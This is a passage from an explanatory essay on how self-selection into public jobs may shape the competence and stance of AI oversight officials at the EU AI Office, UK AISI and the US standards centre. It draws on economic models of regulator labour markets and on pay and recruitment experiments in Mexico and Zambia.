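# How self-selection shapes the skills and attitudes of AI safety regulators

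## What AI safety regulators are and how self-selection could shape them

An AI safety regulator is a public official who tests, monitors or regulates the most capable AI models. Many people with the technical skill for that work could also take a job at a lab, meaning a company that develops such models, and the lab would usually pay more. Economists use the term self-selection for the way people sort themselves into jobs by deciding whether to apply, accept, stay or leave. Because of self-selection, regulators may be more or less skilled than lab employees, keener on public service, more worried about AI, or more attracted to a steady salary. Any of these differences could make government oversight of AI better or worse, and it is not obvious in advance which.

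Few researchers have studied officials who regulate AI directly. These officials' organisations are young, and most of what researchers know about self-selection among regulators comes from older agencies, such as those that regulate banks and medicines.

Only one of the three main public organisations in the field can punish a company, so the word "regulator" needs care. The broader term is "oversight body", which means a public organisation that tests, monitors or regulates advanced AI, whether or not it can enforce rules.

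### The three main oversight bodies

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, the Act lets the Commission evaluate these models, request information and measures from the companies that provide them, and apply sanctions. *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), a pitch to job applicants on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the steps in order. Officials first ask for documents and test results. If the answers do not satisfy them, they open a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. If that fails too, they can test the model themselves, and a company that refuses access risks a fine. They can also ask the company to fix the model, restrict it, or take it off the EU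 market. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which dates from November 2023, has nothing comparable. It describes itself as a research organisation within government. Its staff test leading models before and after release, study safeguards, and brief policymakers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a new model before release or that a company will act when the two disagree about safety. In September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from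 AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute can no longer take that access for granted.

AISI currently tests and advises, but British law may change. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers were more guarded in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), where they undertook to explore strengthening the bill. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and to work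 with AISI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The list does not include any power to demand a model, fine a company or stop a release.

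An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that companies may decline and that officials gain no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House finalised a framework for this testing in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation therefore gets access to models by agreement. In 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships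 With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

An official in Brussels who finds a fault in a product may therefore decide whether it stays on sale, while one in London or Washington has to persuade someone else to act.

### Where the sorting happens

Maya and Daniel are hypothetical engineers with the same degree and marks, and each has spent three years testing AI models. An oversight body and a lab are both hiring.

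The first sorting point is the application. Maya applies to both the lab and the oversight body. Daniel has a mortgage and applies only to the lab, so the oversight body can't consider him. The second sorting point is hiring, which depends on both the employer's decision and the candidate's. Both employers offer Maya a job, and she takes the public post. Only her decision is self-selection, but an interviewer who prefers a certain kind of candidate can shift the make-up of the staff just as much.

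The third point is staying. After two years, a lab offers Maya a much larger salary. She turns it down, while a colleague with a similar offer accepts. Anyone with offers decides again every year whether to stay. The last point is leaving, and it matters where people go. Suppose Maya eventually joins a lab, and in the same month Daniel, uneasy about what he has seen at his lab, quits to join the oversight body. Both have gone through the "revolving door", the movement of staff in either direction between a regulator and the industry it regulates. Their first jobs no longer show which of them works for the regulator and which for a lab.

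If enough people choose as Maya and Daniel did, the two workforces will differ. A selection effect is the part of that difference caused by who joins and stays, rather than by how the job changes them.

Oversight bodies influence who applies by how they describe the work. The 2024 pitch on artificialintelligenceact.eu warned that the EU office was "probably not for everyone" and stressed enforcement powers that the safety institutes lack, policies that affect millions of lives, and early chances at leadership in a growing organisation. That would appeal both to people who want to hold companies to account and to people who want to advance quickly. The AI Security Institute presents itself as something like a startup inside government, with close ties to the companies. CAISI's mission, on the NIST page, includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by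 foreign governments. The three bodies probably attract different applicants, though their pitches are only weak evidence of who actually applied.

### Three explanations for one gap

Suppose a survey asks staff at an oversight body and at an AI lab how strict the rules on AI should be, from 0 to 100, and the officials average 70 while the lab staff average 50. What produced the 20-point gap?

If officials hold stricter views than lab staff, the cause could be selection, meaning that the officials already held those views when they applied. The workplace could also have shifted either group's views. Officials may work with colleagues who, like them, spend their days reading about incidents, while lab staff may work with people who are proud of the product and may own shares in the company. A third possibility is an incentive effect, which is a change in how someone does their present job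 because of a reward they expect from it, such as a later job in industry. An official who hopes to join a lab may go easy on labs or, less obviously, may be tougher on them to show off knowledge that a lab would pay for.

A little notation shows why the survey cannot settle the matter. Let $Y_1$ be the score a person would give after working at the oversight body, and $Y_0$ the score the same person would give after working at the lab. The gap between the two group averages then splits into two parts:

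$$E[Y_1 \mid \text{body}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{lab}] = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{body}] + \big(E[Y_0 \mid \text{body}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{lab}]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the job's effect on the officials' views. The term in brackets is selection, or how much the two groups' views would differ even if everyone had gone to the lab. The survey measures only the left-hand side. Nobody can observe $E[Y_0 \mid \text{body}]$, the views the officials would hold had they taken the other job. The first term also combines the effects of the workplace and incentives.

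The same 20-point gap could have arisen in different ways. Selection might account for all of it. The two groups might instead have started out identical, with the workplace adding 20 points. Or the officials might have arrived 30 points stricter and then lost 10 because they hoped for lab jobs. The remedy depends on the explanation. If selection produced the gap, changing the job advert could change how strict the office is. If the workplace produced it, recruitment hardly matters, because almost anyone who joined would end up scoring 70. If the hope of lab jobs made officials less strict, the lost 10 points could be restored by a cooling-off rule, which limits what former officials may do for industry for a period after they leave. Such a rule could also put off good applicants, which would alter selection too.

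Researchers can get better evidence by questioning people before their first day, following the same individuals for years, or studying what happens when the rules on later employment change. Tracking an office's average over time is not enough, because departures alone can change it. Suppose five officials score 80 and five score 60, for an average of 70. If three of those who scored 60 leave, the average rises to about 74 even though nobody has changed their mind.

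Decisions are a poor guide to attitudes as well, because officials work within a mandate. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the US centre's focus areas, which included spreading the use of AI through the American economy and tracking competition with China. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to the White House (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). NIST still issues guidance, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what a user can do. But a mild document from such a body could reflect staff with mild views, or staff who had no room to write a harsher one.

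The same caution applies to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public's. Capture can occur without a revolving door, the movement of people between industry and regulators, and the reverse is also true, though critics often cite the revolving door as proof of capture. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led the governance team at OpenAI, which shows where she gained some of her experience but not whose side she takes. A body that relies on the labs' goodwill to see their models also has a reason not to annoy them, even if none of its staff ever wants a job there. ABC News reported that some critics of CAISSI's new reporting line fear the centre will mute its findings in deference to the industry, which would be capture through the White House rather than through anybody's career plans.

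### Competence, stance and personal risk aversion

"Better regulators" can refer to competence or stance. Competence is the technical skill needed to judge an AI model or a company's claims about it. Stance is how strict or lenient a regulator is inclined to be, including how serious they think the risks are.

A recent test illustrates the difference between competence and stance. CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The best models got roughly 67% right, and models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous, FedScoop reported. It takes competence to work out whether 67% means that a novice could now make something harmful, or only that the models can reproduce textbook chemistry. Whether the government should then press a model's developer to delay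 a release is partly a matter of stance, and two equally able chemists could disagree about it even if they agreed on every technical point. A strict official who lacks the competence may restrict a harmless model and miss a dangerous one.

Low pay may affect both the strictness and the competence of regulators at the same time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has drawn strong technical staff into government despite offering less than private employers. If people accept the lower pay because they worry about AI, the pay gap makes the staff stricter. If the most skilled candidates refuse because they have the best outside offers, it makes the staff less competent.

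"Attitude to risk" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean personal risk aversion, which is a dislike of uncertainty in one's own pay or career, or it can mean a belief about how dangerous AI is. A person can have either without the other. One engineer might take a permanent government post for the pension and think the talk of catastrophe is overblown. Another might take the risk of giving up a lab salary for a short contract at a new institute because she thinks catastrophe is likely. Evidence that regulators are careful with their own money therefore does not show how careful they will be with an AI model.

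A cautious engineer could reasonably choose either a government job or a lab job, because it is unclear which is more secure. Public employment may be less secure than people tend to think. In April 2026 the US centre's new director lost the post within days, ABC News reported, and the next one resigned after a few months. In June a House committee was still advancing a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Lab jobs are uncertain too, since part of the pay may come in shares that could soar or collapse in value.

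## Economic models of who chooses to become a regulator

When Maya took the public post, she gave up a larger salary at a lab. Economists who model choices like hers assume that she valued something about the job besides money. They usually call this public service motivation, meaning the value a person places on serving the public, apart from pay. Their models concern banks, tax offices and police forces, not AI. The models show which assumptions would make regulators less skilled or stricter than the people they regulate, but they are not evidence that regulators actually are. Whether the results apply to AI depends on whether those assumptions hold there.

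*Managerial Talent, Motivation, and Self-Selection into Public Management* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2010) describes three ways in which earlier economists modeled the motive for public service. Some assumed that people care how good a public service is, whoever provides it. Others assumed that people care about their own contribution, or that they simply like having a public job, however much they get done there. An engineer who cares only about the quality of oversight has no reason to join a body that could hire somebody equally good in her place. One who cares about her own contribution wants a post where her tests make a difference, and one who likes public jobs as such would be happy in any of them. The motive need not be noble, and Delfgaauw and Dur cite the public administration scholars Perry and Wise, who in 1990 counted the excitement and self-importance of taking part in public affairs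 alongside the desire to serve.

### How the better job can get the less skilled workers

Many people believe that bank regulators are less able than bankers. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) presents a model in which this gap arises because regulating is the more attractive job, rather than from the more obvious cause, low government pay.

The model has two kinds of worker, skilled and less skilled, and two kinds of employer, banks and regulatory agencies. In either job, a skilled worker succeeds with probability $q_H$ and a less skilled worker with a lower probability, $q_L$. Success for a banker means a project that earns the bank $p$, and for a regulator it means a useful report, which establishes whether a particular banker has broken the rules. Banks compete for staff until workers are paid everything they bring in, so a banker of type $i$ earns $q_i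 p$ on average. Agencies try to get as many useful reports as they can from a fixed budget.

Each job also has an attraction besides pay. Regulators get an intrinsic benefit $\Delta$, which might be public service motivation, a liking for power, or skills that will come in useful later. Bankers get the chance to cheat, which is worth $\varphi$ to them on average once they allow for penalties. The net benefit of regulating is $b = \Delta - \varphi$, and everyone values it equally. Workers will therefore regulate for up to $b$ less than a bank would pay them, so an agency has to offer at least $q_i p - b$. It gets a useful report with probability $q_i$, which means that each report costs it

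$$\frac{q_i p - b}{q_i} = p - \frac{b}{q_i}$$

If $b$ is positive, the discount $b/q_i$ is larger for less skilled workers because $q_L$ is smaller, so their reports cost less. An agency that wants as many reports as possible hires them first, and hires skilled workers only if it runs out of less skilled ones and still has money left.

Bond and Glode give an example in which skilled workers succeed two times in three, less skilled workers succeed one time in three, and a success is worth 300. Banks pay skilled workers 200 and less skilled workers 100. If both types get a net benefit of 50 from working at the agency instead of a bank, the agency can hire them for 150 and 50. It would then pay a skilled worker three times as much as a less skilled one for twice the output. The table also shows the results when the net benefit is zero or negative.

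| Net benefit of regulating | Pay the agency must offer (skilled / less skilled) | Cost of one useful report (skilled / less skilled) | Whom the agency hires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 / 50 | 225 / 150 | Less skilled |
| 0 | 200 / 100 | 300 / 300 | No preference |
| −50 | 250 / 150 | 375 / 450 | Skilled |

At zero, the agency pays the same as a bank. Skilled workers cost twice as much and produce twice as much, so any mix of staff is possible. At −50, the agency has to pay everyone 50 more than a bank would. That premium is a smaller share of a skilled worker's pay, so the agency gets more output for its money by hiring skilled workers. Bond and Glode suggest that policing may be like this because crime offers large gains from misbehaviour, and they would expect police officers to be more skilled than criminals.

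Their net benefit turns negative when cheating is lucrative. Net benefit could also turn negative without cheating if a lab's staff see their work as a mission, although this is an inference from the model and not one of its results. Suppose an engineer values public service at 50. If she also values the lab's mission at 50, the two cancel out and skill no longer affects who goes where. If she values the lab's mission at 100, she is in the bottom row of the table, where the regulator pays more than industry does, 250 against 200. An oversight body on government pay scales would probably fail to hire her. Yet oversight bodies fill posts while paying less than labs, so the people who join them either get a positive net benefit or couldn't have got the lab job. A strong sense of mission at the labs would mainly shrink the pool of people willing to take the pay cut.

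### Bigger budgets, booms and learning on the job

The model goes against the common advice to give regulators more money so that they can match industry's talent. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Bond and Glode argue that a bigger budget would hire more regulators without reversing the skill gap, and that spending the money on the most skilled people would make regulation less effective overall. The model also goes against the common worry that a sense of mission attracts the wrong people. Removing the net benefit of 50 would end the sorting, but it would also raise the cost of the cheapest useful report from 150 to 300, so the agency would get half as many for its money.

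Delfgaauw and Dur reached a similar view of public managers. In their model, people like public work, so public organisations can produce a given amount more cheaply, and an able manager who produces a lot gives up more by working there. They conclude that matching private pay to attract abler managers isn't cost-efficient. They also cite evidence from France, where public employees at the top of the wage distribution earn much less than private ones, but the difference shrinks considerably when researchers follow the same individuals over time. This suggests many of the people with the highest earning power had already chosen the private sector.

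All this advice depends on two ordinary regulators being able to replace one good one. Bond and Glode acknowledge that their results need some substitution of this kind, and that without it the nature of the work determines the mix of skills. Two ordinary inspectors may well get through as many bank files as one excellent inspector, but it is much less clear that two ordinary evaluators can find a dangerous capability that only an excellent one would think to look for. Where they can't, their cheaper report is worthless, and an AI oversight body would be right to pay for skill even though the agency in Bond and Glode's model would be wrong to.

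The model also predicts that skilled regulators leave when industry booms, while less skilled ones stay. Suppose that there are 100 less skilled workers and that the agencies have 9,000 to spend, with the net benefit still at 50. The agencies hire all 100 and bid against each other for them until their pay reaches 75 and a report costs 225 from either type. That leaves 1,500, enough for ten skilled regulators at 150 each. If a success in banking becomes worth 325 instead of 300, the cost of a report rises to 250, and the same budget covers all 100 less skilled regulators but only four skilled ones. Useful reports fall from 40 to 36 as the number of bankers grows, so cheating becomes safer. A budget cut has the same effect.

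When cheating becomes safer, banking becomes more attractive, so regulators cost more to hire and agencies can afford fewer of them, which makes cheating safer still. Bond and Glode show that one country could therefore have many regulators and little misconduct while another with the same regulatory budget has few regulators and a lot of misconduct. Researchers can use career records from financial regulators to test whether the best people leave in booms. If they do, AI oversight bodies have had to recruit at a bad time, during a boom in AI.

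In another version of the model, regulators learn on the job. Young workers who start at an agency are more likely to be skilled later in life than those who start at a bank, and this training is the only intrinsic benefit of agency work. Older workers no longer benefit from the training, so they compare pay. Suppose agencies pay 225 for each success and banks pay 300. Moving to a bank then raises a skilled worker's pay by 50 and a less skilled worker's by 25. If moving also has drawbacks equivalent to losing 40 in pay, such as lost contacts or inconvenience, only skilled workers move. The agency therefore recruits less skilled people, trains them, and loses those who become skilled.

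Bond and Glode warn that banning regulators from moving to banks would make young regulators more expensive to hire, because they accept low pay partly for the chance to leave later. A cooling-off rule for AI officials could similarly raise hiring costs if recruits see the job as training for a lab. Bond and Glode also suggest that successful bankers may finish their careers as regulators if rich people put a higher monetary value on the satisfaction of public service. Lab employees with valuable shares might do the same, though the model doesn't predict how many would.

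Bond and Glode include personal risk aversion in only one version of their model, where all workers dislike uncertain pay equally and employers can't see who is skilled. Employers use bonuses to attract skilled workers, who are more likely to earn them, and give less skilled workers a guaranteed salary. Regulators therefore tend to have safer pay than bankers even though they are no more cautious, so an official's steady salary is weak evidence that she sought one.

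### If some people value the work more than others

The assumption that everyone gets the same benefit from regulating looks doubtful, since a skilled regulator catches more wrongdoers and may enjoy the job more for that reason. Bond and Glode tested the assumption by adding a reward $d$ for each useful report, so that a worker of type $i$ gets $\Delta + q_i d$. The sorting still occurs as long as the fixed part $\Delta$ exceeds the gain from cheating and $d$ is no larger than $p$. With a reward of 60, for example, the agency can now hire the skilled worker for 110 and the less skilled one for 30. A report costs 60 less from either of them, at 165 and 90, so the less skilled worker is still cheaper per report. But Delfgaauw and Dur find no sorting by ability in either direction when people care *only* about what they produce.

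Both results assume that satisfaction rises in proportion to output, and they can fail if it doesn't. If each type has its own net benefit $b_i$, the cost formula implies that skilled workers are cheaper whenever $b_H/q_H$ is greater than $b_L/q_L$. In the example, a skilled worker would have to value the job more than twice as much as a less skilled one. If they valued it at 120 and 50 respectively, a report would cost 120 from the skilled worker and 150 from the less skilled one, so the agency would hire skilled people first. Bond and Glode don't prove this result, but it isn't far-fetched for AI, where one of the few people able to find a particular danger may feel far more than twice as useful as an average evaluator.

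People also differ in how much they like regulatory work, for reasons unrelated to skill. Bond and Glode show that the sorting then depends on the worker who is undecided between the two jobs. It holds if that worker would get a positive benefit from regulating, which is the case whenever more people like the work than there are posts. Oversight bodies are small, so they can easily meet this condition.

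Differences of this kind would keep some skilled people at the regulator. If agencies pay 225 per success and banks pay 300, a skilled worker gives up 50 by choosing to regulate, and a less skilled worker gives up 25. If skill and devotion are otherwise unrelated, the skilled regulators must therefore be more devoted on average. This too is an inference. If people who are more devoted to the work are also more worried about AI, the most competent officials would also tend to be the most worried.

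The result can fail altogether if industry pay rises too slowly with skill. Bond and Glode give the example of workers who all have the same good outside option when they bargain over wages, whatever their ability. Skilled workers then give up less by leaving industry. Labs are unlikely to pay this way.

### Why a biased official can be useful

Bond and Glode's model does not address regulators' stance, because its regulators are neither strict nor lenient. Prendergast (2007) focused on officials' sympathies in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* and argued that officials should be biased. The 2004 working version, which has the same title, sets out the reasoning.

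An official has to decide whether a client gets something, such as a visa, a welfare payment or an operation. Finding the right answer takes effort. Her superiors can't see how hard she tries and don't give her a bonus for it, though she may lose her job if an investigation finds a mistake. Her feelings about the client can also motivate her. Whether sympathy or dislike makes her work harder depends on whether the client gains from accurate decisions.

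A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a sympathetic doctor takes more trouble over the diagnosis. A tax cheat wants the inspector to get it wrong. An inspector who felt for him would have a reason to look less closely, and one who disliked tax cheats would have a reason to keep digging. Let $\beta_1$ be what the client gains when a deserved "yes" replaces a mistaken "no", and $\beta_0$ what the client gains when a deserved "no" replaces a mistaken "yes". Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ be the chances that a mistaken "no" and a mistaken "yes" get corrected later. Sympathy makes the official work harder if

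$$\beta_1(1-\rho_1) + \beta_0(1-\rho_0) > 0$$

and hostility does so if the sum is negative.

Complaints push the sum down, which favours a hostile official. Clients complain about mistakes that hurt them and keep quiet about mistakes that help them, so a careless official does them less harm. In an example with invented numbers, a lab needs permission to release an AI model. Permission is worth 10 to the lab whether or not the model is safe, so $\beta_1$ is 10 and $\beta_0$ is −10. The lab appeals and gets 60% of mistaken refusals reversed, while only 20% of mistaken permissions are discovered. The sum is 10 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.8 = −4, so an official who dislikes labs does a better job.

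Now suppose that releasing a dangerous model would ruin the lab's reputation, so that a justified refusal is worth 5 to the lab. The sum becomes 10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.8 = 8, and the sympathetic official is the more careful investigator. Whether AI oversight needs officials hostile to labs therefore depends partly on how much labs stand to lose from a disaster.

This result may not carry over to AI regulators, for two reasons. First, hostility to a company is only one part of stance, and an official can think AI extremely dangerous while liking the people at the labs. Second, and more seriously, bias is safe in Prendergast's model because superiors see the evidence an official gathers and she can't recommend anything it doesn't support, so her bias affects only how hard she looks. Few ministers or senior civil servants can check a technical evaluation of an AI model, so a biased official might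 slant the findings as well as work harder on them.

### Why moderates may stay away

Even if a certain bias is useful, the right people may not apply. Prendergast assumes that applicants know their own sympathies, but the employer doesn't and picks at random from whoever applies. Under these assumptions, if sympathies vary widely enough, the staff come from both ends of the range.

Consider an office where sympathy for clients is useful. Sympathy in the population runs evenly from 0 to 60, and half of the staff work hard. These numbers are invented to fit the model:

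- Someone who joins and works hard expects pay of 180 and puts in effort that costs her 420. Her clients do better than they would with an average hire, which is worth 6 to her for each point of sympathy. She comes out ahead only if her sympathy is above 40.
- Someone who joins and coasts expects 120, because he is more likely to lose the job. His clients do worse than they would with an average hire, which costs him 6 for each point of sympathy. He comes out ahead only if his sympathy is below 20.

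People whose concern for the clients is between 20 and 40 don't apply. They don't care enough to do the job well, but they care enough to leave it to someone who would do it better. If some people actively dislike the clients, they are the most eager to take the job and do little work, because they enjoy the harm this does to them.

Higher pay brings people in from both edges of the gap, attracting hard workers with sympathy just below 40 and coasters with sympathy just above 20. If the coasters are more numerous, average effort falls. If pay is high enough, everyone applies and the staff become a cross-section of the population. *Incentives and the Sorting of Altruistic Agents into Street-Level Bureaucracies* (Buurman and Dur, 2008) describes a similar problem with bonuses, in a model of officials who must help some clients and penalise others. On flat pay, the job attracts the most sympathetic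 people, and they don't penalise anyone. Bonuses get some officials to impose penalties, but they also raise total pay and can draw recruits from both the top and the bottom of the range of sympathy.

At an AI oversight body, the two extremes might be people who want to restrain the labs and people who want to restrain the regulator. If half the staff scored 20 on the earlier scale from 0 to 100 and half scored 80, the office would average 50, which would describe it very poorly. Prendergast expects this split only where officials have strong feelings about the outcome and real discretion over it. It is unlikely at a driving-licence office, for example, where few clerks take the job to influence outcomes. By that reasoning, the European AI Office, which can restrict a product, should attract both extremes more strongly than bodies that can only test and advise.

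Prendergast accepts that the model fits best where people care about outcomes and not about their own involvement. A pacifist who cares only about the number of people killed should join the army and shoot as few as possible, because the soldier who took his place would shoot more. Pacifists don't generally do this, because they mind doing the shooting themselves. Someone who believes that no company should build more powerful AI might likewise refuse to sign off releases, even if her replacement would be much less strict. Some officials also learn how they feel about the people they regulate only after they start. Prendergast concedes that the job may shape their preferences, in which case officials in a divided office needn't have been divided when they applied.

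### Trading salary for influence

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a model in which discretion can also help the government keep officials whose private-sector pay it can't afford to match. A legislature hires an official for up to two periods and sets her discretion, which is how far she may move policy from what the legislature would choose. The official is either a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay. Either type can put effort into studying the subject, and an official who has done so knows how a policy will turn out. After the first period, either type can leave for a private job that pays more.

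The slacker doesn't study, because it wouldn't raise his pay in either job, and he leaves as soon as he can. The zealot can use what she learns to get the outcomes she wants. The legislature has good reason to give an expert more discretion, since an expert can adjust a policy to circumstances the legislature couldn't foresee.

Suppose the private job pays 40 more, studying costs 30, and half of all recruits are zealots. An expert zealot is sure to stay if she values setting policy herself, with her expertise and wider discretion, at least 55 more (40 + 0.5 × 30) than leaving it to an uninformed newcomer. The share of zealots matters because the newcomer might also be a zealot and might also study, so the more zealots there are, the easier it is for each to leave the work to the next. Gailmard and Patty write that discretion "is a substitute for money, but only for zealots".

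In their model, the legislature can either grant discretion and get experts with their own agenda, or withhold it and get clerks who learn little and soon move on. It never gets neutral experts, the ideal of the civil service, because people without an agenda have no reason to become expert. This result depends on the assumption that government doesn't pay people for acquiring expertise. An oversight body that could raise an evaluator's salary when she mastered a new field would have another way to keep her.

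Gailmard and Patty also work out when nobody bothers to become an expert:

- officials expect to lose their jobs soon;
- private pay is too far above government pay;
- studying is too costly;
- officials' views are so far from the legislature's that it won't trust them with discretion;
- nearly everyone is a zealot, so that each can rely on the next.

Job security reassures cautious people, but it also gives officials time to use what they have learned. If the model is right, we can infer that the quick turnover of directors at the US centre in 2026 and the doubt over its legal footing discouraged its staff from learning things that are useful only there. However, expertise ought to be worth a lot in AI, because the results of AI policy are very hard to predict. Gailmard and Patty find that neither side gains much from expertise when policies have predictable results.

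Bodies that only test and advise can offer recruits less discretion than regulators with enforcement powers. They may be able to offer influence instead, such as early access to AI models and the attention of ministers. The economic model does not show whether policy-minded engineers would accept that in place of real authority.

### Where the models disagree

The models disagree about how skilled new regulators are. Bond and Glode expect regulators to be less skilled than the people they regulate whenever the net benefit of regulating is positive, and Delfgaauw and Dur expect much the same of public managers. Burani and Barigozzi (2014) studied a mission-oriented firm and a profit-oriented one that compete for the same workers. When neither can employ everyone, the motivated workers join the mission-oriented firm and the rest join the other, whatever their ability. In *Competition for Talent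 when Firms' Mission Matters*, Barigozzi and Burani (2019) model a non-profit and a for-profit firm, and either can end up with the more skilled workers, depending on which has the competitive advantage. So a finding that AI officials were as skilled as lab staff would count against applying Bond and Glode's assumptions to AI, but it wouldn't rule out motivation as a factor in who joins.

The models differ most sharply on who leaves. Bond and Glode expect the regulators who have learned the most to go to industry, while Gailmard and Patty expect them to stay and those who have learned nothing to leave. The predictions differ because they concern different kinds of knowledge. In Bond and Glode's model, skill is worth as much in a bank as in an agency. Gailmard and Patty consider expertise that loses at least part of its value outside government, such as knowledge of an agency's records and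 procedures. An AI evaluator acquires both kinds. Labs also need people who can test AI models for dangerous capabilities, but they have less use for someone who knows how to steer an enforcement case through the European Commission. An oversight body might therefore lose its best testers and keep its best administrators, which a single figure for staff turnover would not show.

Gailmard and Patty's zealots all want to move policy in the same direction, whereas Prendergast's recruits want to move it in opposite directions. A survey of new staff before their first day could distinguish these two patterns if the results included the spread of their views as well as the average.

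The models also disagree about higher pay. In Gailmard and Patty's model, it helps to keep experts, unless it exceeds private pay, in which case slackers stay too. In Prendergast's, it may attract people who care less about the work. Bond and Glode think extra money is better spent on hiring more regulators than on hiring more skilled ones. An employer can test part of this quite cheaply by advertising the same public job at different salaries and comparing who applies, and economists have run such experiments.

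## Experiments on pay, motivation and risk-taking in public employment

In the summer of 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents for 167 of the country's most deprived municipalities. The agents would report to the federal government on which public services each place lacked. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive to test whether higher pay attracts more capable people, and whether those people care less about public service. The programme advertised the same job in 106 towns, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) in 65 towns chosen at random and 3,750 pesos in the other 41.

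Towns were randomly assigned the higher or lower salary, so a consistent difference between the two groups of applicants must come from the salary. Comparing a well-paid agency with a badly paid one could not show this, because the agencies would differ in many other ways.

### Higher pay, ability and motivation

The 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam on their reasoning, personality and motives. Those in the high-wage towns scored half a point higher on a 12-question reasoning test. This is a modest difference of 0.19 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant in a high-wage town would score higher than about 58% of those in low-wage towns. Previous earnings differed more. Applicants in low-wage towns had earned an average of 3,480 pesos a month in their last job, and those in high-wage towns had earned about 820 more. The higher salary also doubled the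 number of applicants per town who had earned more than 5,500 pesos a month.

High-wage applicants also scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service motivation, but they were about ten percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year. They were no less likely to have volunteered and were equally generous in a hypothetical game about sharing money. Applicants for a public job have a reason to exaggerate their public spirit, but Dal Bó and colleagues looked for misreporting and found no sign of it.

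Many economists had expected higher pay to attract less devoted people. In the model that Dal Bó and colleagues use, a person applies if the salary plus the value she places on public service is at least what she could earn elsewhere. Someone who could earn 120 elsewhere will apply for a job that pays 100 only if she values public service at 20 or more. If the salary rises to 110, a value of 10 is enough. So if devotion is unrelated to earning power, the new applicants are less devoted than those who would have applied at the lower salary.

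Now suppose that people with more earning power also tend to be more public-spirited. Ana could earn 100 elsewhere and places no value on public service, while Luis could earn 120 and values it at 10. At a salary of 100, only Ana applies. At 110, Luis applies too, raising the applicants' average ability and public spirit. The Mexican results fit this second case. Earning power and public spirit may not go together in other professions, and the effect of a pay rise on the motivation of AI specialists would depend on whether they do in that field.

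Higher pay also made candidates more likely to take the job. The programme picked eligible applicants at random and tried to make them an offer. Of those picked, about 43% took the job at the lower salary, against 58% at the higher one. Few people refused outright at either salary. Most of the difference came from candidates the recruiters could not reach when they called three or four weeks after the exam, some of whom had probably found other work. At the lower salary, every extra ten kilometres between home and the posting cut the chance of acceptance by 2.7 percentage points, while at the higher salary distance hardly mattered.

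### From better applicants to better work

The Mexican experiment ended with hiring, so it can't show whether the high-wage recruits did the job better. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) followed recruits into the job in Zambia. In 2010 the government there was creating a civil service post for health workers in remote villages, work that charities had previously organised, often with volunteers. Officials wanted stronger technical skills but worried about how a career ladder would affect motivation. The health ministry's director of human resources asked the researchers, "Will they be connected to the community?"

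In half of the 48 districts, the posters had the phrase "boost your career" and listed the more senior jobs that people might reach. Posters in the other half had the question "Want to serve your community?" Neither version mentioned pay.

Hope of promotion may make any worker try harder, which would be an incentive effect rather than a selection effect. To separate the two, the ministry told all recruits about the same promotion prospects once they had joined, and trained them together for a year. The researchers checked whether this worked by asking each recruit to divide 50 beans among cards that named benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career prospects than the others. After the training, the two groups gave similar answers. Any remaining difference in their work should therefore come from differences in who applied.

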